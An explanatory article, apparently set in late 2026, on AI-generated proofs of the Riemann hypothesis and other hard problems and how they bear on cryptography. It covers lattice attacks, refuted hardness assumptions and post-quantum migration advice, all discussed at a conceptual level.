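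The remaining danger was a bug in Lean's own kernel, like the one Hulin found in July. Several kernels, written by different programmers in different languages, checked the exported proof. Rubinstein used nanoda, which checked 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other entries and found no errors. Two others, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. They read an export with no runnable code, so a malicious program hidden in the archive could not have interfered with them.

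Some of the longest checks were still running on 22 November. Buzzard was waiting for one of them, a full run of comparator, the official tool for testing untrusted proofs. Three days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran comparator in its strictest mode on this version, and after five hours all six kernels had accepted it. Anyone who distrusts the original archive can therefore rely on this one, which is less than a hundredth as long.

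On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI and believed he had proved the generalized hypothesis. An expert had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours, people using AI models reported problems in it. Alpöge's proof is far longer, but checking it does not depend on an expert noticing mistakes.

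### A proof that nobody can yet explain

No one can yet explain the whole Riemann proof, and Maier notes that this includes Alpöge. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models, but it assumes the central inequality, reducing it to thirteen further hypotheses without proving any of them outright. A mathematician who reads the guide will know how the parts of the proof fit together but will still depend on Lean for the hardest part.

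This does not make the theorem any less certain. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now use them without that condition. They can do so without understanding the proof, just as they can use a verified calculation that nobody has repeated by hand.

Mathematicians would need to understand a proof to adapt its ideas to other problems. Tao had worried in early September that an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem might spoil it as a source of further advances. Mathematicians often value a hard problem mainly for the methods they develop while working on it, and they have less reason to develop them if they already have a proof that no one can read. Tao could describe the strategy of the unforced Navier–Stokes proof on the day it appeared, but he expected the Riemann proof to take some time to digest. Sernau's short version suggests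 that at least the Riemann proof's length will be less of an obstacle than it first seemed.

### The problems still open

Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), last checked on 21 November, lists the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis as the only two problems with solutions announced in 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, discusses no others.

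Mathematicians have proved the basic form of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture for elliptic curves for which a certain associated function has at most a simple zero. Such a curve has either finitely many solutions in fractions or infinitely many, all obtained from a finite set of them by repeatedly adding or subtracting one particular solution. The general case is open. The Hodge conjecture holds for shapes with up to three complex dimensions, and the first unsettled cases have four. Physicists calculate successfully with Yang–Mills theory, but nobody has constructed it rigorously in four dimensions. Solving the problem requires both constructing the theory and proving that it has the mass gap.

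It is hard to tell whether these problems are beyond present AI, because companies publicize their successes more readily than their failures, and outsiders don't know how much computing they have used on the open problems. A single failed attempt is also weak evidence that a problem will stay open. Anthropic reported a failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August, and a proof followed within three months.

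### Why nobody has received a prize for the new proofs

A computer-checked proof does not by itself earn a million dollars. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets four main conditions:

- A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, or another outlet that the institute approves, has published the solution.
- At least two years have passed since that publication.
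- Mathematicians around the world generally accept the solution.
- The solution answers the questions in the official description of the problem.

The institute then decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the field, to examine the solution. It does not accept solutions sent directly to it. For the Navier–Stokes problem, it will consider a proof of either smoothness or breakdown.

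The dispute over Navier–Stokes may matter for the award. The institute pays special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and it can give part of the award to the people who had them. It can also withhold the prize if it cannot decide who deserves the credit. Perelman posted his first paper on the Poincaré conjecture in 2002, and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010. According to Daily Baltic, he declined it because the institute had not included Richard Hamilton, whose work he thought essential to his own.

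In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (September 2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote that the problem had "apparently been settled" and called its own process deliberately unhurried. In December it praised the Riemann proof as an event of enormous historical significance, but wrote that reaching the "required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. The institute acknowledges that its rules date from a time when computer verification was far less developed. It still wants both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, and a Lean certificate provides only correctness.

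Even if a journal had published one of the new proofs in the first week of December 2026, the institute could not award a prize for it before December 2028. OpenAI has said it will not seek the Navier–Stokes prize.

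## Whether solving a Millennium problem breaks any cipher

No cipher relies on a Millennium problem staying unsolved, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would not by itself let an AI read encrypted messages. An AI able to prove it may well be good at finding attacks, but it would still have to find them. Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture more than twenty years ago without weakening any cipher. No common cipher involves fluid flow, the mass gap in Yang–Mills theory or the shapes in the Hodge conjecture. The other three problems concern prime numbers, elliptic curves and the difficulty of computation, all of which matter to cryptography.

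### The Riemann hypothesis and factoring

Large primes are already easy to find, though some popular articles have warned that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would make them easier to find, and so make RSA easier to break. A program that creates a 2,048-bit RSA key tests random odd numbers until it finds two primes of about 1,024 bits each. The prime number theorem, proved in 1896, implies that about one odd number in 355 of that size is prime. Sophie Schmieg's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (Key Material, 2026) gives this estimate as the one reason the theorem matters to cryptographers, and its short answer to what the Riemann proof means for cryptography is "nothing at all".

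An attacker has to find out which two primes someone multiplied together. For example, 1,649 is 17 × 97, and its smaller factor must be one of the 12 primes below 41. The Riemann hypothesis gives a rough count of such primes but doesn't help identify 17. Schneier (2018) drew the same distinction in *New Findings About Prime Number Distribution Almost Certainly Irrelevant to Cryptography*, when readers asked about an earlier result on primes. A 2,048-bit key has more than 10³⁰⁵ candidates for the smaller factor, so even a rule that listed the primes in order would be useless.

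Attackers could also have used the hypothesis before anyone proved it. A program runs the same way whether or not anyone has proved why it works, and anyone can check the factors it finds by multiplying them. In 1971 Daniel Shanks published a factoring method whose speed is guaranteed if a generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. The number of steps it takes is roughly the fifth root of the number being factored, or about 2⁴¹⁰ for a 2,048-bit key, compared with 2¹¹⁷ for the number field sieve. The sieve's estimated speed also depends on unproved assumptions, but people have used it to set factoring records for decades.

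The final proof also added less to number theory than its fame suggests. An AI had already proved that no nontrivial zero of the zeta function lies more than 3/8 from the critical line. According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), that result already had most of the full hypothesis's implications for number theory.

### Miller's primality test

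The proof does turn some conditional guarantees into theorems. One of them concerns a test for primes that Gary Miller published in 1976.

If 91 were prime, then raising any whole number from 1 to 90 to the power 45 and dividing by 91 would leave a remainder of 1 or 90. But 2⁴⁵ leaves 57, so 91 is not prime. The test shows this without finding the factors, 7 and 13. It can miss a composite number if the base is unlucky. For example, 10⁴⁵ leaves 90. For a number n, Miller's full test also checks other powers when n − 1 is divisible by 4.

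Miller showed that, if a generalized Riemann hypothesis holds, a tester only has to try a fairly small number of bases. Eric Bach later proved that the bases up to 2(ln n)² are enough, which means about a million for a 1,024-bit number. This has been a theorem since November 2026, so a number that passes for all those bases is certainly prime.

Programs that create keys had little need for this guarantee because they usually choose the bases at random. For any composite number, at least three-quarters of the possible bases show that it is composite, so its chance of passing the test with 40 random bases is less than one in 10²⁴. In 2002 Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a slower test that doesn't depend on any unproved hypothesis. All these tests help people create keys, but none of them factors a number.

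### What an attacker might take from the proof

A proof's methods can be more useful to attackers than its conclusion. Attackers have borrowed from pure mathematics before, as when they used Kani's theorem to break SIKE. The long chains of theta lifts in the Riemann proof might also be useful in cryptanalysis.

Schmieg's argument gives some reason to doubt that proving the Riemann hypothesis would break a cipher. She divides number theory into analytic, algebraic and arithmetic branches and stresses that they have little to do with one another in this case. The zeta function belongs to the analytic branch. The longest part of the Riemann proof bounds sums over very many primes, while an attacker needs information about one particular number or curve.

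The theorem itself gives attackers nothing new, but until mathematicians can explain the whole proof, they can't be as sure that its methods won't help attackers.

### Elliptic curves over the fractions

The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture concerns solutions in fractions to the equations of elliptic curves. Bitcoin also uses an elliptic curve, but its equation, y² = x³ + 7, has no solutions in fractions. Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1, uses remainders as coordinates, and the equation then has about 1.158 × 10⁷⁷ solutions.

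The conjecture starts from the number of solutions for each prime. An attacker already knows that number for secp256k1, because in 1985 René Schoof published a fast way to count the solutions. The conjecture is not about the discrete logarithm problem.

In 1998 Joseph Silverman proposed an attack that connected the two settings. The attacker takes several combinations of G and K and looks for a curve over the fractions that passes through matching points. If some combination of the new points adds up to zero, the same combination of the original points does too, which usually reveals the private key. Such coincidences are rare, so Silverman used ideas from the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture to choose curves on which they might be more common. He and four colleagues, including Neal Koblitz, later found that the coincidences were still far too rare at the sizes cryptographers use. A proof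 of the conjecture would not make the attack work, since Silverman had already assumed that those ideas were right.

### If P and NP differ

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* calls P versus NP the only Millennium problem with immediate practical consequences. Those consequences depend heavily on whether P equals NP.

Most experts expect a proof that P and NP differ. Such a proof would not speed up any known attack. It would also not show that any cipher is secure, because the problems behind today's public-key systems are probably not among the hardest in NP.

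Whoever has Alice's private key can quickly prove whether it is even or odd. For the hardest problems in NP, every yes answer has a short proof, but it seems that not every no answer does. A traveller can prove that a route through every city exists by showing it, but nobody knows a short way to prove in general that no route exists.

Yes-or-no problems in which either answer has a short proof have tended to turn out easy. In *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, Recht (2026) can name only three that still lack a fast method: factoring, discrete logarithms and telling whether a loop of string is really knotted. A fast method for recognizing primes was found in 2002, and in November 2026 OpenAI published fast methods for several problems about games. This pattern shows why someone could find a fast way to recover private keys even if P and NP differ, though it does not prove that factoring is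 easy.

### If P equals NP

A proof that P equals NP would threaten ciphers only if it led to an algorithm fast enough to use at the key sizes people use. The proof might not contain a new algorithm. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a program that runs all possible programs in turn, gives the shorter ones more time and checks every answer they produce. If P equals NP, Levin's program already recovers private keys in polynomial time. But if the shortest fast program is 1,000 bits long, Levin's program takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as long as running that program directly.

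AI has already produced an algorithm that is fast only in theory. In October 2026 OpenAI published one for satisfiability, a standard hard problem in NP where the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. It beat a limit that many researchers had believed in. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better version tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

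An algorithm that solved NP-complete problems quickly in practice would break every common cipher and hash function, leaving little secure beyond the one-time pad. It could also search for mathematical proofs, since Lean can check them quickly. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) recalls a joke that a proof of P = NP would earn $7 million, because its author could use it to solve the other six Millennium problems.

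Lance Fortnow, the complexity theorist who wrote that post, would welcome such an algorithm because it could also help cure diseases. His co-blogger Bill Gasarch doubts that civilization would come through the transition well. Fortnow argues that AI already provides many of the same benefits without destroying cryptography, and asks what, besides breaking codes, people would still need P = NP for.

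### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, each consistent with what mathematicians could prove about computation. They are still useful for seeing how much more than P ≠ NP cryptography needs.

| World | What is true there | What cryptography can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or something nearly as strong holds | Almost nothing beyond one-time pads |
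| Heuristica | Some NP problems are hard, but typical ones are easy | Almost nothing beyond one-time pads |
| Pessiland | Typical problems can be hard, but no one-way functions exist | Almost nothing beyond one-time pads |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Ciphers with a shared key, hash functions and signatures |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | All of these, and secret messages between strangers |

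Impagliazzo describes five possible worlds by imagining a teacher trying to stump the young Carl Friedrich Gauss. In Algorithmica, Gauss can solve any problem whose answer the teacher can check. In Heuristica, hard problems exist, but the teacher takes about as long to find one as Gauss takes to solve it. In Pessiland, the teacher can easily find a hard problem but cannot produce the answer either. Minicrypt is the first of these worlds where the teacher can create a hard problem together with its answer, as Alice does when she picks a private key and computes an address from it. In Cryptomania, the teacher can also agree on the answer with another pupil while Gauss hears everything they say.

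A proof that P and NP differ would rule out Algorithmica and leave the other four worlds possible. Online shopping relies on the world being Cryptomania, because the browser and the shop must agree on a secret over a public network. AES, SHA-256 and the basic idea of Bitcoin need only Minicrypt. Bitcoin needs signatures, but Leslie Lamport showed in 1979 that these can be built from hash functions alone. A fast attack on the discrete logarithm problem would make Bitcoin's present signatures worthless, but it would not prove that the world is Minicrypt, since other public-key systems might remain secure.

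Impagliazzo defined the five worlds by how the work needed to solve problems grows with their size, so AES might still protect messages in Algorithmica if the algorithms there were too slow to use.

### VP and VNP

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, but in November AI settled a simpler version that Leslie Valiant had proposed in 1979. His version covers computations that only add and multiply.

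For a 2-by-2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In a larger table, both use every product that takes one entry from each row and each column, but the determinant subtracts half of these products while the permanent adds them all. A 30-by-30 table has about 2.7 × 10³² products. Computing its determinant takes roughly ten thousand multiplications, but the best known methods for the permanent take around 2ⁿ steps for an n-by-n table. Valiant's conjecture, written VP ≠ VNP, is that the number of steps for the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of n.

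Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released another later the same day. Both have Lean versions. Aaronson (2026) compares their results in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's minimum number of steps grows like 2 raised to a multiple of (log n)^(4/3), while OpenAI's uses the exponent 5/4 instead of 4/3. Any fixed power of n is 2 raised to a multiple of log n, so both minimums eventually exceed any fixed power of n, but slowly. For a 1,000-by-1,000 table, if the unknown multiple is 1, Anthropic's minimum is about 3 million steps, while the best known methods need around 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

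Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains why this does not settle P versus NP. A computation that only adds and multiplies may be much weaker than an ordinary program, which can also inspect a number's digits and decide what to do next. Shoup's theorem has a similar gap because it covers only generic attacks.

Cryptography is one reason P versus NP is so difficult. In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich studied a common kind of argument, which they called a natural proof. It finds a property that most random functions have and no easily computed function has, then shows that a particular function has the property, so small circuits cannot compute it. A computer that can test for that property quickly can also tell pseudorandom functions from random ones. So if strong pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can separate P from NP. Aaronson thinks the new proofs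 avoid this obstacle because they end with diagonalization, a much older technique that constructs an object to differ from every item on a list.

### How near an answer is

Aaronson and Fortnow both believe that P and NP differ, so neither expects the answer to break a cipher. They disagree about how soon anyone will prove it.

Aaronson lowered his estimate of the chance that P and NP differ from 97 to 95 per cent after OpenAI's satisfiability algorithm, then raised it to 96 after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. On 25 November, he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far". OpenAI's proof that multiplying large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^(9/4) steps had shocked him most. He had never expected any proof that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than proving that P and NP differ.

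In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that neither a person nor a machine will prove P ≠ NP in his lifetime. A proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible neural network of reasonable size, and he sees no good approach. He compares having language models work on it to "getting many cavemen working together to get to the moon".

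One reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months. The reader pointed out that proving the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, also required ruling out every possible arrangement, and mathematicians eventually did it. Fortnow admits that he underestimated AI in 2022, when he failed to imagine that it would be finding proofs itself within five years.

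Fortnow has the better argument about the mathematics. The two results that impressed Aaronson most, on permanents and on multiplying tables, concern computations that only do arithmetic, and neither provides a way to handle ordinary programs. But Aaronson has better evidence about the pace, because AI proved both within two days, after people had worked on such questions for decades. For a proof to come soon, AI would have to find a new method for ordinary programs, and its recent successes are only indirect evidence that it can.

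## Whether long-trusted hardness assumptions survive AI search

P versus NP is still open, but in the autumn of 2026 AI disproved several narrower beliefs about which problems are hard. Those results are relevant to the second disagreement among the three views, which is about how strongly decades of failed attempts indicate that a problem is hard.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

In the 3SUM problem, a program has to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. For the list −11, −4, 2, 3, 7, 9, the answer is yes, because −11 + 2 + 9 = 0. In the simple textbook method, the program sorts the list, then takes each number in turn and looks for two others that cancel it. For −11, it needs a pair that adds up to 11. It starts with the smallest and largest of the remaining numbers, −4 and 9, which add up to only 5, so it moves up from −4 to 2 and finds the pair. Each number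 takes at most about n moves, so the whole list takes about n² steps.

The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the quickest route between every two towns on a map. If the direct road from A to B takes 50 minutes, but A to C takes 10 and C to B takes 20, going through C is 20 minutes faster. The standard method, which dates from 1962, takes each town as a possible stopover and checks whether it shortens the trip between each pair of towns. For n towns, there are n possible stopovers and about n² pairs, which makes about n³ checks, or about a billion for 1,000 towns.

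Researchers had improved both methods, but never by enough to lower the exponents 2 and 3, and they came to assume that no one could. They also found many other problems for which a faster solution would lead to a faster solution to one of these two. Such a link is called a reduction, a way of turning any case of one problem into cases of another. Reductions made the assumptions useful, because a researcher who failed to find a faster method for a new problem could often explain the failure by showing that such a method would also speed up 3SUM.

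*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both assumptions. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm and later checked the main results in Lean. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the algorithm. The table leaves out constant factors, which they describe as "enormous".

| Problem | Old number of steps | New number of steps | Saving when n is a million | Size at which the work halves |
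|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 | 1.1% | n ≈ 2 × 10³⁷⁶ |
| All-pairs shortest paths | n³ | n^2.9995 | 0.7% | n ≈ 10⁶⁰² |

No computer could store inputs of the sizes in the last column. Ryan Williams's older shortest-paths algorithm, from the 2010s, looks better at practical sizes. It divides n³ by a factor that grows roughly like 2 to the power √(log n), with an unstated multiple in the exponent. If that multiple is 1, the factor is about 22 for a million towns. The new result refuted the assumption even though it saves less than 1 per cent. The older one did not refute it, because its factor eventually becomes smaller than any fixed power of n, however small that power is.

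### How the new algorithm works

Known reductions turn both problems into questions about overlapping sets. Suppose a library has N readers, records which of D subjects each reader likes, and needs to know how many subjects certain pairs of readers share. A program can compare the two lists for each pair, which takes D multiplications per pair, or it can use fast matrix multiplication, which computes the counts for all N² pairs together. When the library needs only a small fraction of the pairs, most of the counts from fast matrix multiplication go unused, but comparing the lists one pair at a time is still no faster.

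The new algorithm runs only the parts of a fast matrix multiplication that are needed for the wanted pairs. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried this themselves with better-known algebraic identities, but without success. The new algorithm uses an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981 and a multiplication method that Don Coppersmith built on it in 1982.

Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, show where the saving comes from. When D is 2, comparing one pair of lists normally takes two multiplications. In their version, the program adds six products and subtracts a seventh. The six are also used for many other pairs, and only the seventh is computed for this pair alone. If each shared product is used for 100 pairs, each pair needs an average of 0.06 shared products plus its own, or 1.06 multiplications instead of two.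 For longer lists, the program repeats this step, halving their length each time. However, the table must have about 6 × 10³¹ rows for each shared product to be used for 100 pairs.

A reduction written to show that a problem is hard also means that a faster algorithm for that problem speeds up the one reduced to it. The overlapping-sets problem had seemed reliably hard because 3SUM and shortest paths both reduce to it. When it turned out to be slightly easier, the same reductions made those two easier, along with dozens of related problems. Some assumptions survived. Nobody has a comparable speedup for finding four numbers that add up to zero, and nobody knows whether a program can find three points on a line among n points in much less than n² steps.

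### A hypothesis about satisfiability

Alman and Vassilevska Williams gave two reasons for thinking satisfiability was different. It has no known reduction to the overlapping-sets problem, and 3SUM had long shown a weakness that satisfiability had not. If only comparisons between sums of a few numbers are counted, 3SUM can be solved in not much more than n steps, and nobody knew of a similar result for satisfiability. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about satisfiability, even though no such weakness had been found.

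Under the hypothesis, each additional variable in a formula eventually multiplies the work by at least some fixed factor above 1, such as 1.01. The new algorithms' running time grows slightly more slowly than the hypothesis allows. This changes nothing in practice yet, as Szeider calculated for OpenAI's version. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), the useful quantity is the threshold size at which the new method starts to beat the best old one.

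Researchers have responded by adopting weaker assumptions. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose relying instead on a hypothesis from 1990, which still rules out, for example, an algorithm that takes only about 2 to the power n^0.99 steps on n variables. They show that the usual arguments for hardness still work under this hypothesis, but with weaker conclusions. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) rebuilds some of the lost results on a different assumption, roughly that finding k people who all know one another becomes much harder as k grows, even with a method tailored to each k.

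### Lattices and noisy equations

None of these problems protects anyone's messages. Lattice problems do, because NIST's main post-quantum standards depend on them.

A lattice is a regular grid of points reached by taking whole-number steps along certain arrows. The arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1) reach every point with whole-number coordinates. So do (5, 8) and (8, 13), although they point in almost the same direction. Suppose we want the grid point nearest to (2.3, 3.2). With the first pair of arrows, rounding each coordinate gives (2, 3), which is correct. With the second pair, the target is 4.3 steps along one arrow and −2.4 along the other. Rounding these to 4 and −2 leads to (4, 6), well away from the correct point.

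Anyone can find a better pair of arrows in two dimensions, but nobody knows a fast way to find a better set in several hundred. This difficulty underlies "learning with errors", where an attacker sees many sums computed from a secret list of numbers, each with a small error added. The sums without their errors form a lattice point, and the errors move it slightly. An attacker who could find the nearest lattice point could remove the errors and recover the secret.

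The plain version needs large keys, because each sum uses its own random list. Ring-LWE saves space by deriving many lists from one. With four entries, the lists might be:

- (3, −2, −9, −5)
- (5, 3, −2, −9)
- (9, 5, 3, −2)
- (2, 9, 5, 3)

Each list is the one above it shifted one place to the right, with the number that falls off the end moved to the front and its sign changed. Four numbers therefore describe all 16 entries. Module-LWE arranges several such blocks in a square, and the number of blocks along a side is called the rank. ML-KEM, NIST's standard for agreeing on secret keys, uses blocks with 256 rows. Its middle version has rank three, so 2,304 numbers describe a table of almost 590,000 entries.

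An attacker might be able to exploit such a regular pattern, and some cryptographers had said so. According to the cr.yp.to blog (June 2026), attacks had damaged ideal lattices, the rank-one kind, so badly that no expert would now recommend relying on them. A well-known 2012 paper had supported Ring-LWE with a reduction from those lattices. Aaronson recalls asking in 2022, when NIST chose its standards, why people did not accept larger keys in exchange for less structure.

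### Anthropic's quantum algorithm for structured lattices

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with proofs in Lean. According to Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026), the company used unreleased Claude models. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) cautions that a formal proof may not cover every claim in the accompanying papers.

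The main result is a quantum algorithm for module lattices of low rank, in which the number of rows in a block, n, is a power of two. For a fixed rank, the number of steps is about n raised to a multiple of log n, which is quasi-polynomial. The best earlier attacks ignored the repeated pattern in these lattices and took exponentially many steps. Among human researchers working on related questions, Bai, Jangir and colleagues (2025), in *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem*, had found a method, also quasi-polynomial, for a quantum problem connected with learning with errors, though it did not break the encryption.

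Anthropic had briefed outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes their Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) as a newly formed panel of 21 experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking the smallest version of ML-KEM with this algorithm would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. A quantum computer running at a billion operations a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 2⁸⁹. The older attacks, which were already infeasible, would take vastly less work than the new one.

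An algorithm's step count can grow more slowly than another's and still be much higher at the sizes people use. Suppose an old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and a new one takes n^(16 log₂ n).

| Rows in a block, n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ steps | 2¹⁰²⁴ steps |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² steps | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ steps |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ steps | 2²³⁰⁴ steps |
| 16,384 | 2⁸¹⁹² steps | 2³¹³⁶ steps |

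The new attack becomes faster only somewhere above 4,096 rows, where both attacks are far too slow to be practical. But this result depends heavily on the multiple of 16. If it were 1, the new attack would take only 2⁶⁴ steps at 256 rows. In Anthropic's algorithm, the corresponding multiple grows with the rank. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Aaronson's later comment that the danger to encryption may depend on whether anyone can improve this dependence on rank. ML-KEM's larger versions gain security by adding blocks while n stays at 256, which increases the rank, the quantity the algorithm handles worst.

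Claude found an attack on HAWK, the signature scheme under review at NIST. The Hacker News (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the attack cuts the work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ for the smallest version, a factor of 67 million, and from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for the next size up. The number of steps still grows exponentially, so a theorist might find this attack less striking than the one on module lattices, but it would be far more useful to someone who wanted to forge a signature.

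### Why officials still recommend lattice standards

The US government adopted ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA, both based on module lattices (Federal Register, 2024). Anthropic said its algorithm had lowered the company's long-term confidence in both. Yet Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that, in the same week, the US National Security Agency, Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and others were urging a fast move to post-quantum systems.

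The advice makes sense because the new standards replace RSA and elliptic curves, which Shor's algorithm breaks on a quantum computer with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. An eavesdropper can also record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a quantum computer exists, so a delay would expose messages people send now.

The experts in CIRG therefore recommend continuing the change, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and combining systems based on different mathematics. If a browser mixes a key from ML-KEM with one from an elliptic curve, an eavesdropper has to break both. The experts also want NIST to standardize more alternatives, even less efficient ones. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), by a cryptographer at the security firm Trail of Bits, advises people who already use the standards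 to do nothing yet, because rushing to switch could introduce mistakes. NIST had made no statement by 1 December, according to Ryan, who expected the assessment to take weeks or months.

This advice could change quickly. CIRG considers it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future. It also mentions that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has already led to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices using ordinary computers. These attacks are also theoretical, but they appeared within weeks of a result that had seemed to concern only logical formulas.

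### Results that confirm hardness

AI search has also shown some problems to be as hard as conjectured. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version in Lean. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002, and specialists had disagreed about whether it was true.

In a unique game, each player picks one of several colours, and each rule links two players so that one player's colour determines the other's. Suppose players A, B and C each pick colour 0, 1 or 2. B must be one more than A, and C one more than B, where 0 counts as one more than 2. A must also equal C. If A picks 0, B must pick 1 and C must pick 2, which breaks the last rule. A's other two choices fail in the same way, so the players can satisfy at most two of the three rules.

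A solver can easily check whether all the rules can hold at once by trying each colour for one player and following the consequences. The conjecture concerns games where satisfying every rule may be impossible. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, distinguishing a game in which 99 per cent of the rules can hold from one in which only 1 per cent can is as hard as any problem in NP. It also covers any other pair of percentages, however close to 100 and 0.

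The proof settles how well a program can approximate many practical problems. Suppose an organizer wants to split guests between two rooms to separate as many pairs of enemies as possible. A method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8 per cent as many pairs as the best split. Researchers had already shown that, if the conjecture holds, guaranteeing noticeably more is as hard as any problem in NP. Now that the conjecture is proved, finding a fast method that guarantees 88 per cent would also prove that P equals NP.

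Anthropic's lattice papers report no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and CIRG considers some of the papers' other theorems a stronger foundation for those systems. But neither these findings nor the Unique Games proof shows that a cipher is secure. The Unique Games result still depends on P and NP being different, and it concerns the hardest cases of a problem rather than the typical ones that ciphers use.

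### Assumptions that AI has not refuted

Any reduction in the exponent, however small, was enough to refute the assumptions about 3SUM and shortest paths. A similar assumption about secp256k1 would be that no attack can improve on the exponent in Pollard's square-root search. An attack that lowered this exponent by the same proportion as the new 3SUM algorithm would refute that assumption, but it would cut 2¹²⁸ steps only to about 2¹²⁷·⁹⁵, a saving of 3.5 per cent. Alice's coin depends on the weaker assumption that no attack is billions of times faster than Pollard's. The new 3SUM algorithm doesn't make such an attack much more likely.

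The refutations weaken the argument that an assumption is safe because it has lasted a long time. People had used the n³ method for shortest paths for 64 years, and two leading specialists had tried nearly the right idea. The missing identity had been in print since 1981. Nobody can rule out a similar overlooked result in the literature on elliptic curves.

A problem's structure seems a better guide than its age to whether it will stay hard under AI search. Anthropic's search found a much better growth rate for lattices with a repeating pattern, but no such improvement for lattices without one. By this standard, hash functions and unstructured lattices deserve more trust than module lattices. Elliptic curves are harder to place, because they have plenty of structure but no publicly known attack gains much from it on curves like Bitcoin's.

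Assumptions can also fail together. One algorithm refuted the hardness assumptions for 3SUM, shortest paths and everything equivalent to them, so ten trusted problems offer little safety if reductions connect them all. This is a good reason to follow CIRG's advice and combine systems from unrelated branches of mathematics.

Our confidence in a surviving assumption should also depend on how hard AI has tried to refute it, which outsiders seldom know. CIRG has asked the AI laboratories to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each. A report that a thousand agents had worked on secp256k1 for a month without progress would be better evidence for its security than another year without an announced attack.

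## What AI has found in the cryptography now in use

Before December 2026, people outside the AI companies could only guess whether AI had found weaknesses in widely used public-key systems. In the first week of that month, US and British agencies and two AI companies confirmed that it had, but none named the systems affected. By 8 December, newspapers had reported further details from unnamed sources, and cryptographers were looking for clues in the official advice.

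### What governments and companies have confirmed

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and sets encryption rules for sensitive US networks, told the operators of those networks to adopt post-quantum cryptography immediately. Tangermann quotes the agency as citing "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) adds that the NSA attributed the discoveries to AI and called them a "significant threat" to encryption.

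The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises civilian organisations, published a similar call the same day. Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and the two AI companies backed CISA's call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The statement is two sentences long and mentions no discovery.

The government had been urging this change for some time to protect against future quantum computers, the threat named in the White House's June executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*. In December, the NSA also cited a danger that had already appeared.

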